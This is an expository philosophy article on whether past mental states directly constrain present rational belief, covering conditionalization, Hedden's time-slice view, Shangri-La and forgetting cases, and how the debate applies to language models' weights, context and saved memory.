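# Can earlier mental states constrain what an agent, human or artificial, should believe now?

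## Background: how the past can bear on present belief

Many rules in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, concern a person at a single moment, such as the rules against believing a contradiction or being surer than the evidence allows. Over the past few decades, some epistemologists have argued that all the basic rules are of this kind, so what a person believed yesterday cannot by itself settle what they ought to believe today. Others think that at least some basic rules link different times. The debate began with human beings but also applies to artificial systems that learn, since their present states have a history too.

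Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* introduces the problem with two cases. In the first, a physicist called Fickle Frank repeatedly changes his mind about quantum mechanics in a single day, without receiving any new evidence. At breakfast he is fairly sure that the Everett interpretation, with its many universes, is correct. By mid-morning he favours the Copenhagen interpretation, at lunch he sides with the de Broglie-Bohm theory, and by afternoon tea he is convinced that some sort of hidden-variable approach must be right. In the second case, people at a physics conference in Frankfurt disagree about the same question. A team from MIT favours Everett, a Cambridge professor favours Copenhagen, a philosopher has written a book defending de Broglie-Bohm, and at least a dozen views have supporters in the hall.

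Frank's day contains much the same spread of opinion as the lecture hall, yet only Frank seems irrational. Why? A natural answer is that people must keep in step with their own earlier opinions in a way that they need not keep in step with their neighbours'. Hedden thinks this answer is wrong. The physicists may differ, on his account, because they have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence at tea as at breakfast; if everyone in the hall shared one body of evidence, they would have to agree as well. (This makes Frank's fault one that he commits at particular moments in the day, and it rests on a disputed assumption about how much a body of evidence settles.)

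### Credences, evidence and the rule for updating

Philosophers who work on this question usually treat belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), with 0.5 being the most uncertain. Evidence is, roughly, the information an agent has that bears on whether something is true. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as evidence, and their disagreement matters to this question.

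A synchronic norm is a rule about how an agent's attitudes at one time should fit together and fit the evidence the agent has at that time. The standard example is that credences should obey the laws of probability, so an agent with credence 0.7 in rain should have credence 0.3 in no rain. A diachronic norm is a rule about how attitudes at one time should fit attitudes at another. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) counts such a norm as a real addition to the synchronic ones if someone could break it without breaking any synchronic norm.

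The best-known candidate is conditionalization. The handbook entry *Conditionalization* calls it the most fundamental diachronic constraint in Bayesian epistemology, the approach that represents belief by probabilities. The entry also gives the thought behind the rule: learning should reflect what one earlier supposed. If you think rain likely on the supposition that the barometer falls, then you should think rain likely when you learn that the barometer has fallen. In symbols, let P0 be your credences before you learn E, and let P1 be your credences after you have learned E and nothing stronger. Then for every hypothesis H:

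P1(H) = P0(H | E)

The right-hand side is your old credence in H given E. If P0(E) is above zero, it equals your old credence in "H and E" divided by your old credence in E.

Suppose a visitor is on her way to a small museum and does not know whether it is open today. She will soon see whether the lights are on. Her credences at breakfast cover four possibilities, and the last column shows the credences conditionalization requires once she sees that the lights are on.

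| Possibility | Credence at breakfast | Credence after seeing the lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Open, lights on | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Closed, lights on | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Open, lights off | 0.02 | 0 |
| Closed, lights off | 0.38 | 0 |

At breakfast her credence that the museum is open is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50, and her credence that the lights are on is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. Her credence that the museum is open, given that the lights are on, is therefore 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, and that should be her new credence. In *Don't Stop Believing*, Carr (2014) explains that in any such update the agent gives credence 0 to every possibility that the new evidence rules out and divides her credence among the rest in the old proportions (here four to one). Carr also points out that once the credence in a possibility has dropped to 0, it can never rise again, so the rule leaves an agent no rational way to lose information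 she once had. Carr calls this consequence strong and fairly controversial.

Suppose that the visitor sees the lights and ends up with credence 0.30 that the museum is open and 0.70 that it is closed. These numbers add up to 1, and she believes no contradiction. Suppose also that the evidence does not determine one exact figure and that 0.30 is reasonable for someone in her position. The only possible fault in her credence is then that it differs from the 0.80 to which her breakfast opinions committed her. A defender of conditionalization as a diachronic norm counts that mismatch as a fault, while someone who accepts only synchronic norms thinks she has gone wrong only if something is wrong with her present state.

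### Direct and indirect dependence

Nobody in the debate denies that the past affects what a person ought to believe now. What she has read, seen and heard has shaped her present opinions, and with a different education she would have different evidence and ought to believe different things. Hedden accepts this, but claims that her earlier attitudes affect what she ought to believe now only through her present mental state. This dependence is indirect. It would be direct if her earlier attitudes made a difference to what she ought to believe even with her entire present mental state held fixed.

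The dispute is therefore about what a person ought to believe, since both camps can agree that yesterday's credence cannot affect today's unless something of it lasts until today. The disagreement shows when we hold the present fixed and vary the past. Suppose two visitors, Ada and Ben, stand at the museum gate at noon in exactly the same mental state, with the same memories, evidence and habits of thought, and both see that the lights are on. At breakfast, Ada's credence that the museum would be open if the lights were on was 0.80, while Ben's was 0.30, but neither has kept any trace of it. Read as a diachronic norm, conditionalization requires Ada to have a credence of 0.80 that the museum is open, and Ben 0.30. On the time-slice view, which holds that all fundamental norms of rationality are synchronic, the same credences must be reasonable for both. The diachronic view holds that at least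 one fundamental norm is diachronic. One can hold it without accepting conditionalization, which is very demanding; Carr, who defends diachronic norms, says that weaker ones would do.

People nearly always keep some trace of what they thought before, so the case is artificial, and the two views imply the same beliefs in most ordinary situations.

A rule can mention the past and still be synchronic. Doody contrasts following through on the plans you made yesterday with following through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday. The first rule depends on what happened yesterday, but the second depends only on what you believe today, so someone with false memories can obey it while ignoring every plan she actually made. Similarly, "keep the credences you had" is diachronic and "keep the credences you seem to remember having" is synchronic, although an observer could not tell which rule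 a person with a good memory was following.

How sharply we can separate direct from indirect influence depends on what counts as evidence. Hedden takes your evidence to depend only on your present mental state. Carr notes that some philosophers identify a person's evidence with what she knows, and others with her current experience. On the strict diachronic principle that Carr puts forward, a person's evidence is all the evidence she has ever received, whether or not she can still access it. On this last reading, the past already bears on present belief, since "believe what your evidence supports" covers evidence that the believer may have forgotten years ago. The blog post *Evidentialism and time-slice epistemology* distinguishes the time-slice view from evidentialism, the view that what one ought to believe depends on one's evidence. People often conflate the two because on both views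 earlier beliefs seem to count only as part of the present evidence, but its author thinks that evidentialists ought to accept diachronic norms on evidence itself.

### Two forms of a diachronic norm

Hedden distinguishes two ways a norm could link present states of mind to past ones. Let S1 be an earlier state of mind and S2 a later one.

- Narrow scope: if you are in S1 at the earlier time, then you ought to be in S2 at the later time.
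- Wide scope: you ought to be such that, if you are in S1 at the earlier time, you are in S2 at the later time.

The difference between the narrow-scope and wide-scope norms shows when the earlier state was a bad one. Suppose a visitor took her breakfast credences from a horoscope, including a credence of 0.99 that the museum is open if its lights are on. Under the narrow-scope norm, she ought to have credence 0.99 that it is open when she sees the lights, however foolish her starting point. The wide-scope norm prohibits only the combination of 0.99 at breakfast and a different credence at the gate, so she could also have complied by never trusting the horoscope. This norm is easier to believe because it doesn't imply that 0.99 is the right credence for her at the gate. But by then she can no longer change what she thought at breakfast, so she can comply only by adopting the horoscope's figure.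 Hedden rejects norms of both kinds and thinks his arguments count equally against both.

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that diachronic norms need not concern which attitude to hold at a given moment. He compares them to a policeman's order, "Don't move!" A person can break that order only over a stretch of time, because nobody moves at an instant. Norms on reasoning could likewise apply to the process of moving from one mental state to another. They could hold even if a person's present state alone determined what she ought to believe at each moment.

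### What to believe, and how one came to believe it

A person can believe what she ought to believe and still hold the belief in a defective way. Epistemologists say a belief has propositional justification if the person ought to hold it, given her evidence, and doxastic justification if she also holds it for the reasons that make it the right one. In Hedden's example, someone takes a blow to the head and happens to wake up with exactly the credences her evidence supports, but she does not hold them on the basis of that evidence. Hedden says his thesis is mainly about what one ought to believe, which he takes to be the more basic notion. He thinks a time-slice theorist should also use present facts to explain the basis of a belief, such as how the person is now disposed to respond to various bodies of evidence.

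Conditionalization does not capture the basis of a belief either. It compares credences before and after, and Podgorski observes that a well-placed series of lightning strikes could rearrange someone's credences in a way that satisfies it. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, makes the complementary point about full beliefs. Two people can start with the same beliefs and finish with the same beliefs, one by a valid inference and the other by a fallacy. In Hlobil's view, the second person has broken a norm that governs the step from the earlier beliefs to the later ones.

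Hlobil does not dispute that what you ought to believe at a time is independent of your attitudes at other times, and Podgorski is willing to grant it for the sake of argument. Both attack Hedden's broader claim that all requirements of rationality are synchronic. So it is quite possible that the past does not directly affect which credence you should have now, but that you can still go wrong in how you arrive at it.

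### Where an AI system keeps its past

Traces of the past are easier to locate in an AI system than in a person, because engineers built the places where the system stores them. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that take in text and assign probabilities to what comes next.

Much of a language model's past is in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over a very large body of text until the model's probabilities come close to the patterns in that text. Fine-tuning then changes the weights further. In one widely used method, people rate the model's answers, developers use the ratings to train a second model that scores answers, and the scores guide changes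 to the first model's weights. Developers can also edit weights directly to change a single belief. It is debatable whether models have beliefs at all, but Hofweber and colleagues think some fine-tuned models may, and they propose to measure a model's credence by the probability that it assents when asked. After training, a model can reproduce some passages from its training texts, but it has no stored copy of them to consult, only their effect on its weights.

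The model's weights usually stay fixed while people use the system, even during long conversations. They change when developers fine-tune, edit or replace the model, which can happen between conversations without any change in the product's name.

The context, which is the text and other input that the model is processing at a given moment, does change during use. It includes the user's messages, any documents or search results that the surrounding software has supplied, and the model's own earlier replies. It grows as the exchange goes on, but material drops out when the session ends or the text outgrows the available space. The model cannot consult that material again unless something else has stored it.

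Some systems therefore keep saved memory as well, in files outside the model that hold notes, summaries or past conversations. The system may add to these files while it works, and users or operators may correct or delete them. The files outlast the session, but a saved note has no effect on an answer until the software, or the model using a tool, loads its contents into the context.

So a model's past affects its next answer only through its weights and its context, just as Ada's past can affect her only through what she still carries at noon. This leaves open what the model ought to believe. A model might give a claim credence 0.80 in March and, after fine-tuning, credence 0.30 in April when asked the same question in the same words. The April weights may contain no trace of the March figure. On the time-slice view, the March figure is relevant only if it is part of the model's present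 evidence, for instance because the context includes a log of it. On a diachronic view, it might matter anyway, if the April model counts as the same agent and diachronic norms apply to changes like fine-tuning.

A system's present state is harder to define than Ada's or Ben's when the system has saved files. A saved note that the system could open but has not is like a diary in a drawer. Hedden's criterion is the present mental state, which does not include a closed diary, though it may include the memory of having written one. The boundary is less obvious for a system that can search its files in a fraction of a second while answering.

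## The case that only the present state matters

On the time-slice view, the same credences must be reasonable for Ada and Ben at the museum gate, whatever they thought at breakfast. Hedden builds his version of the view from two theses:

- Synchronicity: which attitudes you ought to have now does not depend directly on the attitudes you have at any other time.
- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times bear on what you ought to believe in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

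The verdict on Ada and Ben follows from Synchronicity alone. A rule can satisfy Synchronicity and still violate Impartiality. For example, the rule "keep the credences you seem to remember having" depends only on your present state, but it gives your own remembered opinions an authority it doesn't give to a friend's.

A better-known example is Reflection, a principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires you to defer to the credences you expect to have later. If P0 stands for your present credences and P1 for your later ones, then for every hypothesis H and every number n:

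P0(H | P1(H) = n) = n

The idea that you should defer to the beliefs you expect to have later is partly right. Hedden imagines an envelope on your desk that holds the results of your blood tests. Someone tells you that, whatever the results are, you will be optimistic about your health once you have read them. It seems you ought to be optimistic already. But suppose you expect to get drunk tonight and then overestimate how safely you can drive. That expectation gives you no reason to think now that you will drive safely. Similarly, you shouldn't doubt that you are eating the cereal in front of you just because you will have no idea in ten years what you ate today. Several philosophers have therefore added exceptions for times when you expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence. Hedden thinks the amended principle is true but too narrow, because you should also defer to your past self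 about what you were eating ten years ago, and to a weather forecaster who has better data and more skill in interpreting it.

Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, defines the view by a different pair of claims. The first is that what is rational for you at a time depends entirely on your mental states at that time. The second is that these facts about single times are the only fundamental facts about rationality. We may still call someone a rational person, but only to sum up how rational she is from moment to moment. In a passage that *Don't Stop Believing* quotes, Moss also calls it naive to read conditionalization, the classic rule for updating, as literally diachronic. She prefers to read it as a synchronic rule, out of charity to the founders of Bayesian epistemology.

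Moss's claim that nothing else is fundamental goes beyond Synchronicity, which leaves room for norms on reasoning. Hedden also accepts this broader claim, but his arguments are mostly about attitudes at a time, and his critics have emphasized the gap between those arguments and the claim.

### One traveller, two copies

Hedden's main argument uses a kind of case that Derek Parfit made famous. A traveller called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body, vaporises it and at the same moment creates two exact physical and mental duplicates of her, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has survived as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither.

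Suppose Pre had credence 0.80 that the museum was open, given that its lights were on. The first thing Lefty sees in Los Angeles is a live picture of the museum with its lights on. If Lefty is Pre, conditionalization requires her to have credence 0.80 that the museum is open. If Lefty is somebody new, she has no earlier credences of her own, so she can obey conditionalization by picking any reasonable starting prior (a probability function representing how evidence supports hypotheses before any evidence is in) and updating it on all her present evidence. If more than one starting prior is reasonable, her credence that the museum is open might be 0.30.

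This is absurd, Hedden thinks. Nobody needs a theory of personal identity to work out what Lefty should think about a museum. The argument runs as follows:

1. What conditionalization requires of Lefty depends on whether she is the same person as Pre.
2. What Lefty ought to believe depends only on her present evidence.
3. Lefty has the same present evidence whether or not she is the same person as Pre.
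4. So conditionalization is not a correct account of what Lefty ought to believe.

The question is whether Pre's credences put Lefty under any obligation, so it doesn't matter that Lefty will wake up with those credences because the machine has copied them. The case also supports Impartiality. If someone tells Pre, before she steps into the machine, what Lefty and Righty will each believe about quantum mechanics, she can decide how far to trust them without first deciding whether she will be either of them.

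Hedden allows that facts about identity can be evidence. If two people tell you the same thing, their testimony usually loses some of its force when you discover that they were one person in two disguises. But the fact about identity is then part of what you now know, and Hedden doubts that identity is what weakens the testimony. It is weaker because the two reports have a common source, which can also be true of reports from different people. Bob's word adds little to Alice's if he is only repeating what she told him.

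The third premise presupposes a contestable view of evidence. Suppose that Pre once read the museum's opening hours and has completely forgotten them. On Carr's strict principle, which counts forgotten evidence, the opening hours are part of Lefty's evidence if she is Pre and perhaps not otherwise. Someone who holds that principle can't say that Lefty's evidence is settled while her identity is in doubt. A defender of the principle could accept this awkward consequence, but most of Hedden's opponents would rather stop talking about identity.

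### Replacing identity with continuity

Parfit gave more weight to a relation he called R than to identity. R is psychological continuity with the right sort of cause, and both Lefty and Righty bear it to Pre, whether or not either is the same person as Pre. So a diachronic norm could require your credences to fit those of the earlier people to whom you bear R, which would give a definite answer for both copies. Hedden notes that Christopher Meacham has suggested a similar change, replacing identity with "epistemic continuity", though Meacham doesn't commit to an account of what epistemic continuity is.

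Hedden has a technical objection and an explanatory one. The technical objection is that continuity comes in degrees. If an illness leaves a man with a quarter of his old memories and habits, do his old credences bind him a quarter as much? It seems they should bind him less, but Hedden cannot see how to write this into a formula, although he admits that he has no proof that it is impossible. A cut-off point, with full obligation above it and none below, would be arbitrary. Continuity can also branch. In a case of fusion, where surgeons combine two people into one, the resulting person would be continuous with two predecessors, and if one of them had credence 0.80 and the other 0.30, she could not match both. (Hedden puts little weight on fusion, because it is unclear how two sets of beliefs could go into one head in the first place.)

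He thinks the explanatory objection is more important. What you ought to believe depends on things that bear on the truth, such as evidence. Being psychologically continuous with someone who had credence 0.80 is not generally evidence about the museum, so it is unclear why it should constrain your beliefs now.

Podgorski thinks both objections count against conditionalization but not against diachronic norms in general. Since conditionalization ignores how a person got from one set of credences to the next, it is puzzling why it should apply only to people joined by R. On his account, the puzzle goes away if diachronic norms apply to processes such as reasoning, because continuity consists in causal links between mental states, and a piece of reasoning is a pattern of such links. Where there are few links, there is less reasoning to assess, which also answers the objection about degrees.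 Podgorski adds that vague boundaries are a problem for the time-slice theorist too, since it is also a matter of degree whether a creature is the kind of thing that can be rational or irrational at all.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, agrees with Hedden that the metaphysics of identity is irrelevant. In his view, whenever one belief state develops out of another by updating, we can ask how the updating ought to go, and for this purpose Lefty and Righty both count as "you". He also notes that tying the norms to identity has an odd result. Some physicists and philosophers take seriously an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which people constantly undergo something like fission. If nobody survives fission and what you should believe depends on your identity over time, then anyone who notices that she still exists could be certain that this interpretation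 is false, whatever its merits as physics.

The copying case is therefore a strong objection to conditionalization as people usually state it, which refers to *your* old credences, but a much weaker objection to diachronic norms in general. The problem of degrees remains, though. Schwarz grants that it is hard to say where to draw the line, and another of his examples depends on where it is drawn. In that example a person builds a working duplicate of her own brain, and his verdict about what she should then believe requires that the duplicate not count as her, which he calls "admittedly not obvious".

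### Rationality and point of view

Hedden's other argument supports only Synchronicity. It starts from internalism, the view that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given your perspective on the world. A standard illustration is a brain in a vat whose experiences exactly match an ordinary person's, though nearly all its beliefs about its surroundings are false. Internalists think that if the ordinary person is rational, the brain is too, since facts about the outside world affect what you should believe only if they affect your mind. Hedden treats the past the same way. He argues that your perspective is your present mental state, so what you thought last week and how reliable your memory has been can matter only through their effects on that state.

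Hedden wants this premise to be as weak as possible, so he relies only on mentalism, the form of internalism on which rationality depends on your mental states, whether or not you can tell what they are. Another form, accessibilism, makes rationality depend on facts to which you have some special access. It faces an argument by Timothy Williamson that, trivial cases aside, you can be in a mental state of any kind without being in a position to know it.

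Mentalism is weak enough that even Williamson, usually counted among the leading opponents of internalism, can accept it. Williamson holds that your evidence is what you know. Whether you know that it is raining depends partly on the weather, so two people with the same experiences can have different evidence. But Williamson also argues that knowing is a mental state. If he is right, two people who differ in what they know also differ in their mental states, and what each ought to believe can still depend on mental states alone. Hedden counts it in favour of his view that philosophers who disagree so widely could share its starting point. But if knowing counts as a mental state, someone who remembers a journey and someone who only seems to remember it may be in different mental states now because their pasts differ. What they ought to believe now could then depend partly on facts about the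 past.

Critics have mostly challenged the restriction to present states. Carr points out in *Don't Stop Believing* that neither mentalism nor accessibilism, as usually stated, conflicts with diachronic norms. Both make rationality depend on mental states, which could be states at several times. To get Synchronicity, the internalist has to add that only present states count, which is the claim in dispute. Schwarz similarly says that minds are extended in time, so a rule about how a mind should change appeals to nothing outside that mind.

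Podgorski is willing to accept Hedden's use of the word but still thinks the argument fails. He compares it to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At each instant a flying arrow occupies a space exactly its own size, so it does not move at any instant, and Zeno concluded that it never moves. The mistake is to suppose that whatever happens must happen at an instant. According to Podgorski, Hedden shows that what you ought to believe at each instant depends on your state at that instant, but makes Zeno's mistake when he infers that rationality requires nothing else. Internalism, properly generalised, would make your rationality over an interval depend on your mental states during that interval. Podgorski similarly replies to the copying case that even if Lefty's present evidence fixes what she ought to believe, it does not determine whether she reasoned well in coming to believe it.

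This shows that Synchronicity, as Hedden words it, does not establish Moss's stronger claim. But Podgorski grants, for the sake of argument, that an earlier credence cannot directly fix a later one, and Hedden could settle for that. Schwarz's reply is a greater threat to Hedden because it rejects the assumption that the visitor chooses what to believe when she is at the gate. For Schwarz, conditionalization applies to her belief state at breakfast and concerns how that state should change as news comes in, so the rule can hold even if she has no access to her old credences.

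Carr also attacks the analogy between the past and the outside world. In Carr's example, a woman's brain implant keeps changing her beliefs and apparent memories at random. At one moment, by chance, her mental state exactly matches that of an ordinary person with a normal past. Many people feel sure that a brain in a vat is as rational as its ordinary counterpart, but Carr would be surprised if anyone felt sure of this about the woman. Defenders of the time-slice view say that she is doing the best she can in strange circumstances that others have forced on her. Carr replies that the same is true of a man who has taken a drug that makes him believe contradictions, and nobody calls him ideally rational.

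The comparison shows that a person can be blameless and still fall short, but not that the woman with the implant does. The drugged man believes contradictions, so a synchronic norm is enough to explain his failure. Her beliefs fit together at the time, so anyone who finds fault with her has to point to how she came by them. Carr's case for faulting people on that basis rests on other examples, in which people discard evidence or change their minds at random.

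### Two roads to Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius published the sharpest example against conditionalization in 2003. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide a traveller's route to the city. If it lands heads, she goes through the mountains and keeps her memories of the journey for good. If it lands tails, she goes by sea, and just as she enters the city the guardians replace her memories of the voyage with memories of a journey through the mountains. She knows all of this in advance.

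Suppose the coin lands heads and she goes by the mountains. The table gives her credence that she travels, or has travelled, by the mountains.

| Stage | What she has to go on | Credence according to Hedden | Credence by conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | The coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On the road | She sees the mountains | 1, or nearly | 1, or nearly |
| In Shangri-La | She seems to remember the mountains | 0.5 | 1, or nearly |

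The two columns part only in the last row. Once she is in the city, her memories of mountains are no help, because she would have them whichever way she had come. With probability 0.5 for each route, and probability 1 of mountain memories on either, the probability that she came by the mountains given those memories is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Conditionalization cannot change her credence from what it was on the road to 0.5. It changes credences only in response to something learned, and on entering the city she learns nothing that bears on her route, since she already knew she would arrive either way. So conditionalization requires her to keep the credence she had among the mountains. The problem remains even if she was only 0.99 sure on the road, because conditionalization would keep her at 0.99, which is nearly as far from 0.5 as certainty is.

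The case is uncomfortable because nobody has tampered with this traveller's memories. They are accurate, and she got them in the ordinary way. On Hedden's view, she should still give up a true and well-founded belief, merely because the coin could have landed the other way and, if it had, she would not be able to tell now.

A follower of Williamson might object that the two travellers have different evidence. On this view, remembering is a mental state that one can be in only when the thing really happened, so the traveller by the mountains remembers her journey and the traveller by the sea does not. Hedden answers that the mountain traveller loses her knowledge as she walks through the gate. The coin could easily have landed tails, in which case she would have held the same belief falsely, and many philosophers think that a belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge. Hedden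 doesn't claim to have proved that she loses her knowledge, and he adds that any other case in which someone loses knowledge without getting evidence against it would serve his argument equally well.

The view that real memories settle the matter has another problem. If the mountain traveller should have credence 1 in the mountains and the sea traveller, who has only false memories to go on, should have 0.5, then before the toss she can work out that her credence in the mountains on arrival will average 0.75 (half of 1 plus half of 0.5), even though the coin is fair. Schwarz uses a similar case, Three Chests, to raise this kind of problem for the idea that real memories count as evidence and false ones do not.

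In that case, a treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, and you give each a credence of 1/3. You look inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, that night the experimenter puts you into the state you would have been in had you found the chest empty. If your real memories determine what you should believe, your credence in the blue chest on Wednesday should be close to 1 if the treasure is there and 1/2 if it is not, so it rises from 1/3 wherever the treasure is. Schwarz thinks you should instead end with 1/3 for each chest, because you know that your Wednesday beliefs cannot depend on what you saw, and you should therefore update as if you had seen nothing.

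If we apply this advice to Shangri-La, the traveller should have credence 0.5 in the city, as Hedden says. But Schwarz derives this verdict from a norm on how beliefs should change, which he reads as a specification for building an ideal believer. The verdict therefore counts against conditionalization, although it doesn't favour a purely synchronic theory over every diachronic one.

### The forgotten breakfast

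Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem as the Shangri-La case. You are certain this morning that you had cereal for breakfast. Some months from now you will have forgotten it, and you will have learned nothing in the meantime that bears on it. By conditionalization, you should still be certain then that you had cereal on this particular day. Hedden calls this crazy. If you eat cereal on about six mornings in ten, a credence of around 0.6 looks much more sensible. As Williamson had noted, the problem arises because conditionalization assumes that you never lose evidence.

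One way out is to say that conditionalization covers only learning and places no demand on people who forget. Hedden's answer is that it is then only part of a theory, and we still need the rest. Another way out is a more flexible rule that Richard Jeffrey devised for experiences that do not make you certain of anything. Suppose an experience changes your credences across a set of exclusive possibilities E1, E2 and so on, which between them cover every case. Then your new credence in H should be

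P1(H) = P0(H | E1) × P1(E1) + P0(H | E2) × P1(E2) + …

The formula allows P1(E1) to be lower because you have forgotten something. (If you had been completely certain, the formula also needs credences conditional on propositions to which you gave credence 0, which the usual ratio definition leaves undefined.) But if the possibilities can be as fine-grained as you like, any change of credence fits the formula, so the rule forbids nothing. Hedden argues that to give the rule content, we have to restrict it to changes that come from learning, which excludes forgetting.

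Michael Titelbaum's 2013 framework is a more serious attempt to deal with forgetting in a diachronic theory. Put simply, it applies the rule for gaining a certainty in reverse when you lose one. When you learn E, your new credences should match your old ones given E, and when you forget E, your new credences given E should match your old ones. You can't work out much about what your credence in the cereal should now be by comparing just the moments before and after you forget it. But the rule also links times that are further apart. If you have lost the certainty you gained at breakfast, and have gained and lost nothing else relevant, your credence should return to what it was before breakfast, about 0.6. By the same reasoning, the traveller in Shangri-La should return to the 0.5 she had before the toss.

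Hedden does not fully assess this framework. He thinks his own synchronic replacement for conditionalization is simpler and better motivated, even if the two give the same results. He may be right, but that would not show that diachronic norms cannot handle forgetting.

Carr and Schwarz go further and say that forgetting is a failing. Williamson had written that forgetting "is not irrational; it is just unfortunate". Carr answers in *Don't Stop Believing* that it is *epistemically* unfortunate, meaning that it falls short of an ideal. Bayesians already accept ideals that nobody meets. To obey the laws of probability perfectly, you would need to have credence 1 in every truth of mathematics and to distinguish a credence of 0.2 from one of 0.20000000000001. If human limits do not refute those norms, Carr sees no reason why they should refute a norm against losing information. Schwarz says that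 forgetting is irrational in the same way that working on a mathematical problem is irrational, since an ideal agent would already know the answer.

Carr and Schwarz both leave room for advice to imperfect agents. Carr compares rationality to traffic law, which forbids speeding but also requires you to pay the ticket if you get one. Similarly, a person who can't keep her beliefs coherent over time should at least keep them coherent at each time. Schwarz thinks it can even be rational for creatures with limited memory to forget some things. So everyone can agree that you shouldn't be certain about a breakfast you no longer remember. They disagree about whether forgetting it was itself a failure of rationality, and the breakfast case can't settle this because the sensible credence afterwards is the same either way.

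### Your own beliefs and other people's

Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, reached a similar position without relying on copying machines or internalism. He begins by asking why it seems good to keep one's beliefs. For example, he believes that India has more people than the United States but has no idea how he learned it. We don't store our evidence separately, so most of what we have learned survives only in the beliefs it left us with, and we would lose it if we discarded them. Stability is therefore valuable only as a means of keeping what we have learned.

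To test this, Christensen needs a case in which someone could change a belief without any special reason to think it mistaken. He imagines being an amateur with an interest in fish who meets a professional ichthyologist at a party. He has a belief-downloader, which scans both their brains until it finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree, replaces his belief with hers, and turns itself off. He doesn't know beforehand which belief will be replaced, so he has no grounds for suspecting any one of them. Plainly it would be reasonable to use the device with her, and unreasonable to use it with someone who knew less about fish than he did. If the other person were equally well informed, he thinks, using it would neither improve nor reduce his chances of being right.

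The argument depends on that last judgement. If keeping your own beliefs had even a little value of its own, it should tip the balance when everything else is equal, but Christensen finds that it does not. He gets the same result when he imagines using the device on a stranger whose reliability he knows nothing about, provided he has no reason to think himself better or worse than average on the subject.

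He admits that the example has weaknesses. Swapping one belief could make it conflict with others that depend on it, so he limits the example to isolated facts, such as a belief, learned by rote, that there are 17 species of trout. Memory is harder to deal with. If he remembers having thought 17 until a moment ago, he has some evidence against his new belief that there are 18, and if he doesn't remember, he has forgotten part of his own past. He sees no clean way to avoid this problem, but thinks the judgement about the fish still holds.

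Christensen concludes that we should be epistemically impartial: in deciding what to believe from now on, you should give no special weight to an opinion because it is yours. On this view, the ordinary stability of belief is "an artifact of access", since you mostly rely on your own beliefs because they are mostly the only ones you have to hand. Richard Foley had argued that some favouritism is unavoidable, since a person can judge a conflict between her present opinions and other ones only from where she now stands. Christensen accepts that we must judge from our own perspective but denies that this makes us partial, because using a belief when no other is available is different from preferring it to an equally good one because of whose it is.

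Carr has two replies. One is that norms of epistemic rationality apply to states of belief and not to actions such as switching on a machine. If we had to do whatever would make our beliefs more accurate, we would have to read all of Wikipedia. This answers the claim that Christensen *must* use the downloader, but it does not explain what is wrong with the beliefs he has afterwards, which Carr admits is the more troubling question for conditionalization. The other is to replace conditionalization with a more permissive diachronic norm that allows people to lose some information in exchange for more. Christensen's example seems compatible with such a norm. It counts against valuing your old beliefs because they are yours, but a rule against simply discarding what you have learned would protect the learning that Christensen himself values.

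Even some philosophers who reject a purely synchronic theory find impartiality appealing. Podgorski considers Hedden's version well motivated and criticizes Synchronicity instead. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern agree with Christensen that rationality puts no general pressure on a person to keep her credences in line with her earlier ones, any more than with her neighbour's. They argue, however, that it does in particular cases.

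## The case that some norms reach across time

Hedden and Moss both claim that no basic norm of rationality links one time with another. Because the claim is universal, a single good counterexample would refute it, as Carr points out in *Don't Stop Believing*. A defender of the diachronic view therefore doesn't have to prove that people should never forget anything, or that conditionalization is correct.

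The possible norms vary a good deal in strength. The strictest is lifelong conditionalization, on which a rational person updates by conditionalization throughout her life. A milder version applies the rule only between episodes of forgetting. Carr spends more time on diachronic evidentialism, the principle that you should change your epistemic state only by updating on new evidence. Conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule both satisfy this principle, and people who prefer to talk about full beliefs can accept it too. Carr also thinks it escapes the Shangri-La objection, though it is hard to see how, since the traveller learns nothing at the gates that bears on her route. A weaker norm would forbid you to change a rational degree of confidence unless you had gained or forgotten some evidence.

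Epistemic conservatism is weaker still. In one form, it permits you to keep a rational belief as long as you learn nothing that counts against it, but unlike conditionalization, it does not require you to. It can also let you keep a belief after you have forgotten why you hold it, whereas conditionalization requires you to remember the evidence as well.

The table applies these norms to the person who forgets her breakfast and to Fickle Frank, who keeps changing his mind for no reason.

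| Norm | Is forgetting a fault? | Is Frank's change of mind a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong conditionalization | Yes | Yes |
| Conditionalization between episodes of forgetting | No | Yes |
| Diachronic evidentialism | Yes | Yes |
| No change of confidence without gaining or forgetting evidence | No | Yes |
| Conservatism | No | No |

Some conservatives say instead that having a belief is itself some reason to keep it. This version depends only on what you believe now, so a time-slice theorist could accept it without giving up Synchronicity.

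### The study that slipped away

Suppose a man is confident that capital punishment deters crime, and then learns of a study that provides evidence against this. He ought to become less confident. Instead, without meaning to, he discards the evidence. He no longer has any beliefs about the study, and he remains as confident as before. Carr regards this as a standard example of irrationality and thinks it may be the most serious problem for the time-slice view. Discarding evidence involves two moments, one when a person receives the evidence and a later one when their beliefs fail to reflect it. If all norms concern single moments, as the time-slice view holds, nobody can break one just by discarding evidence.

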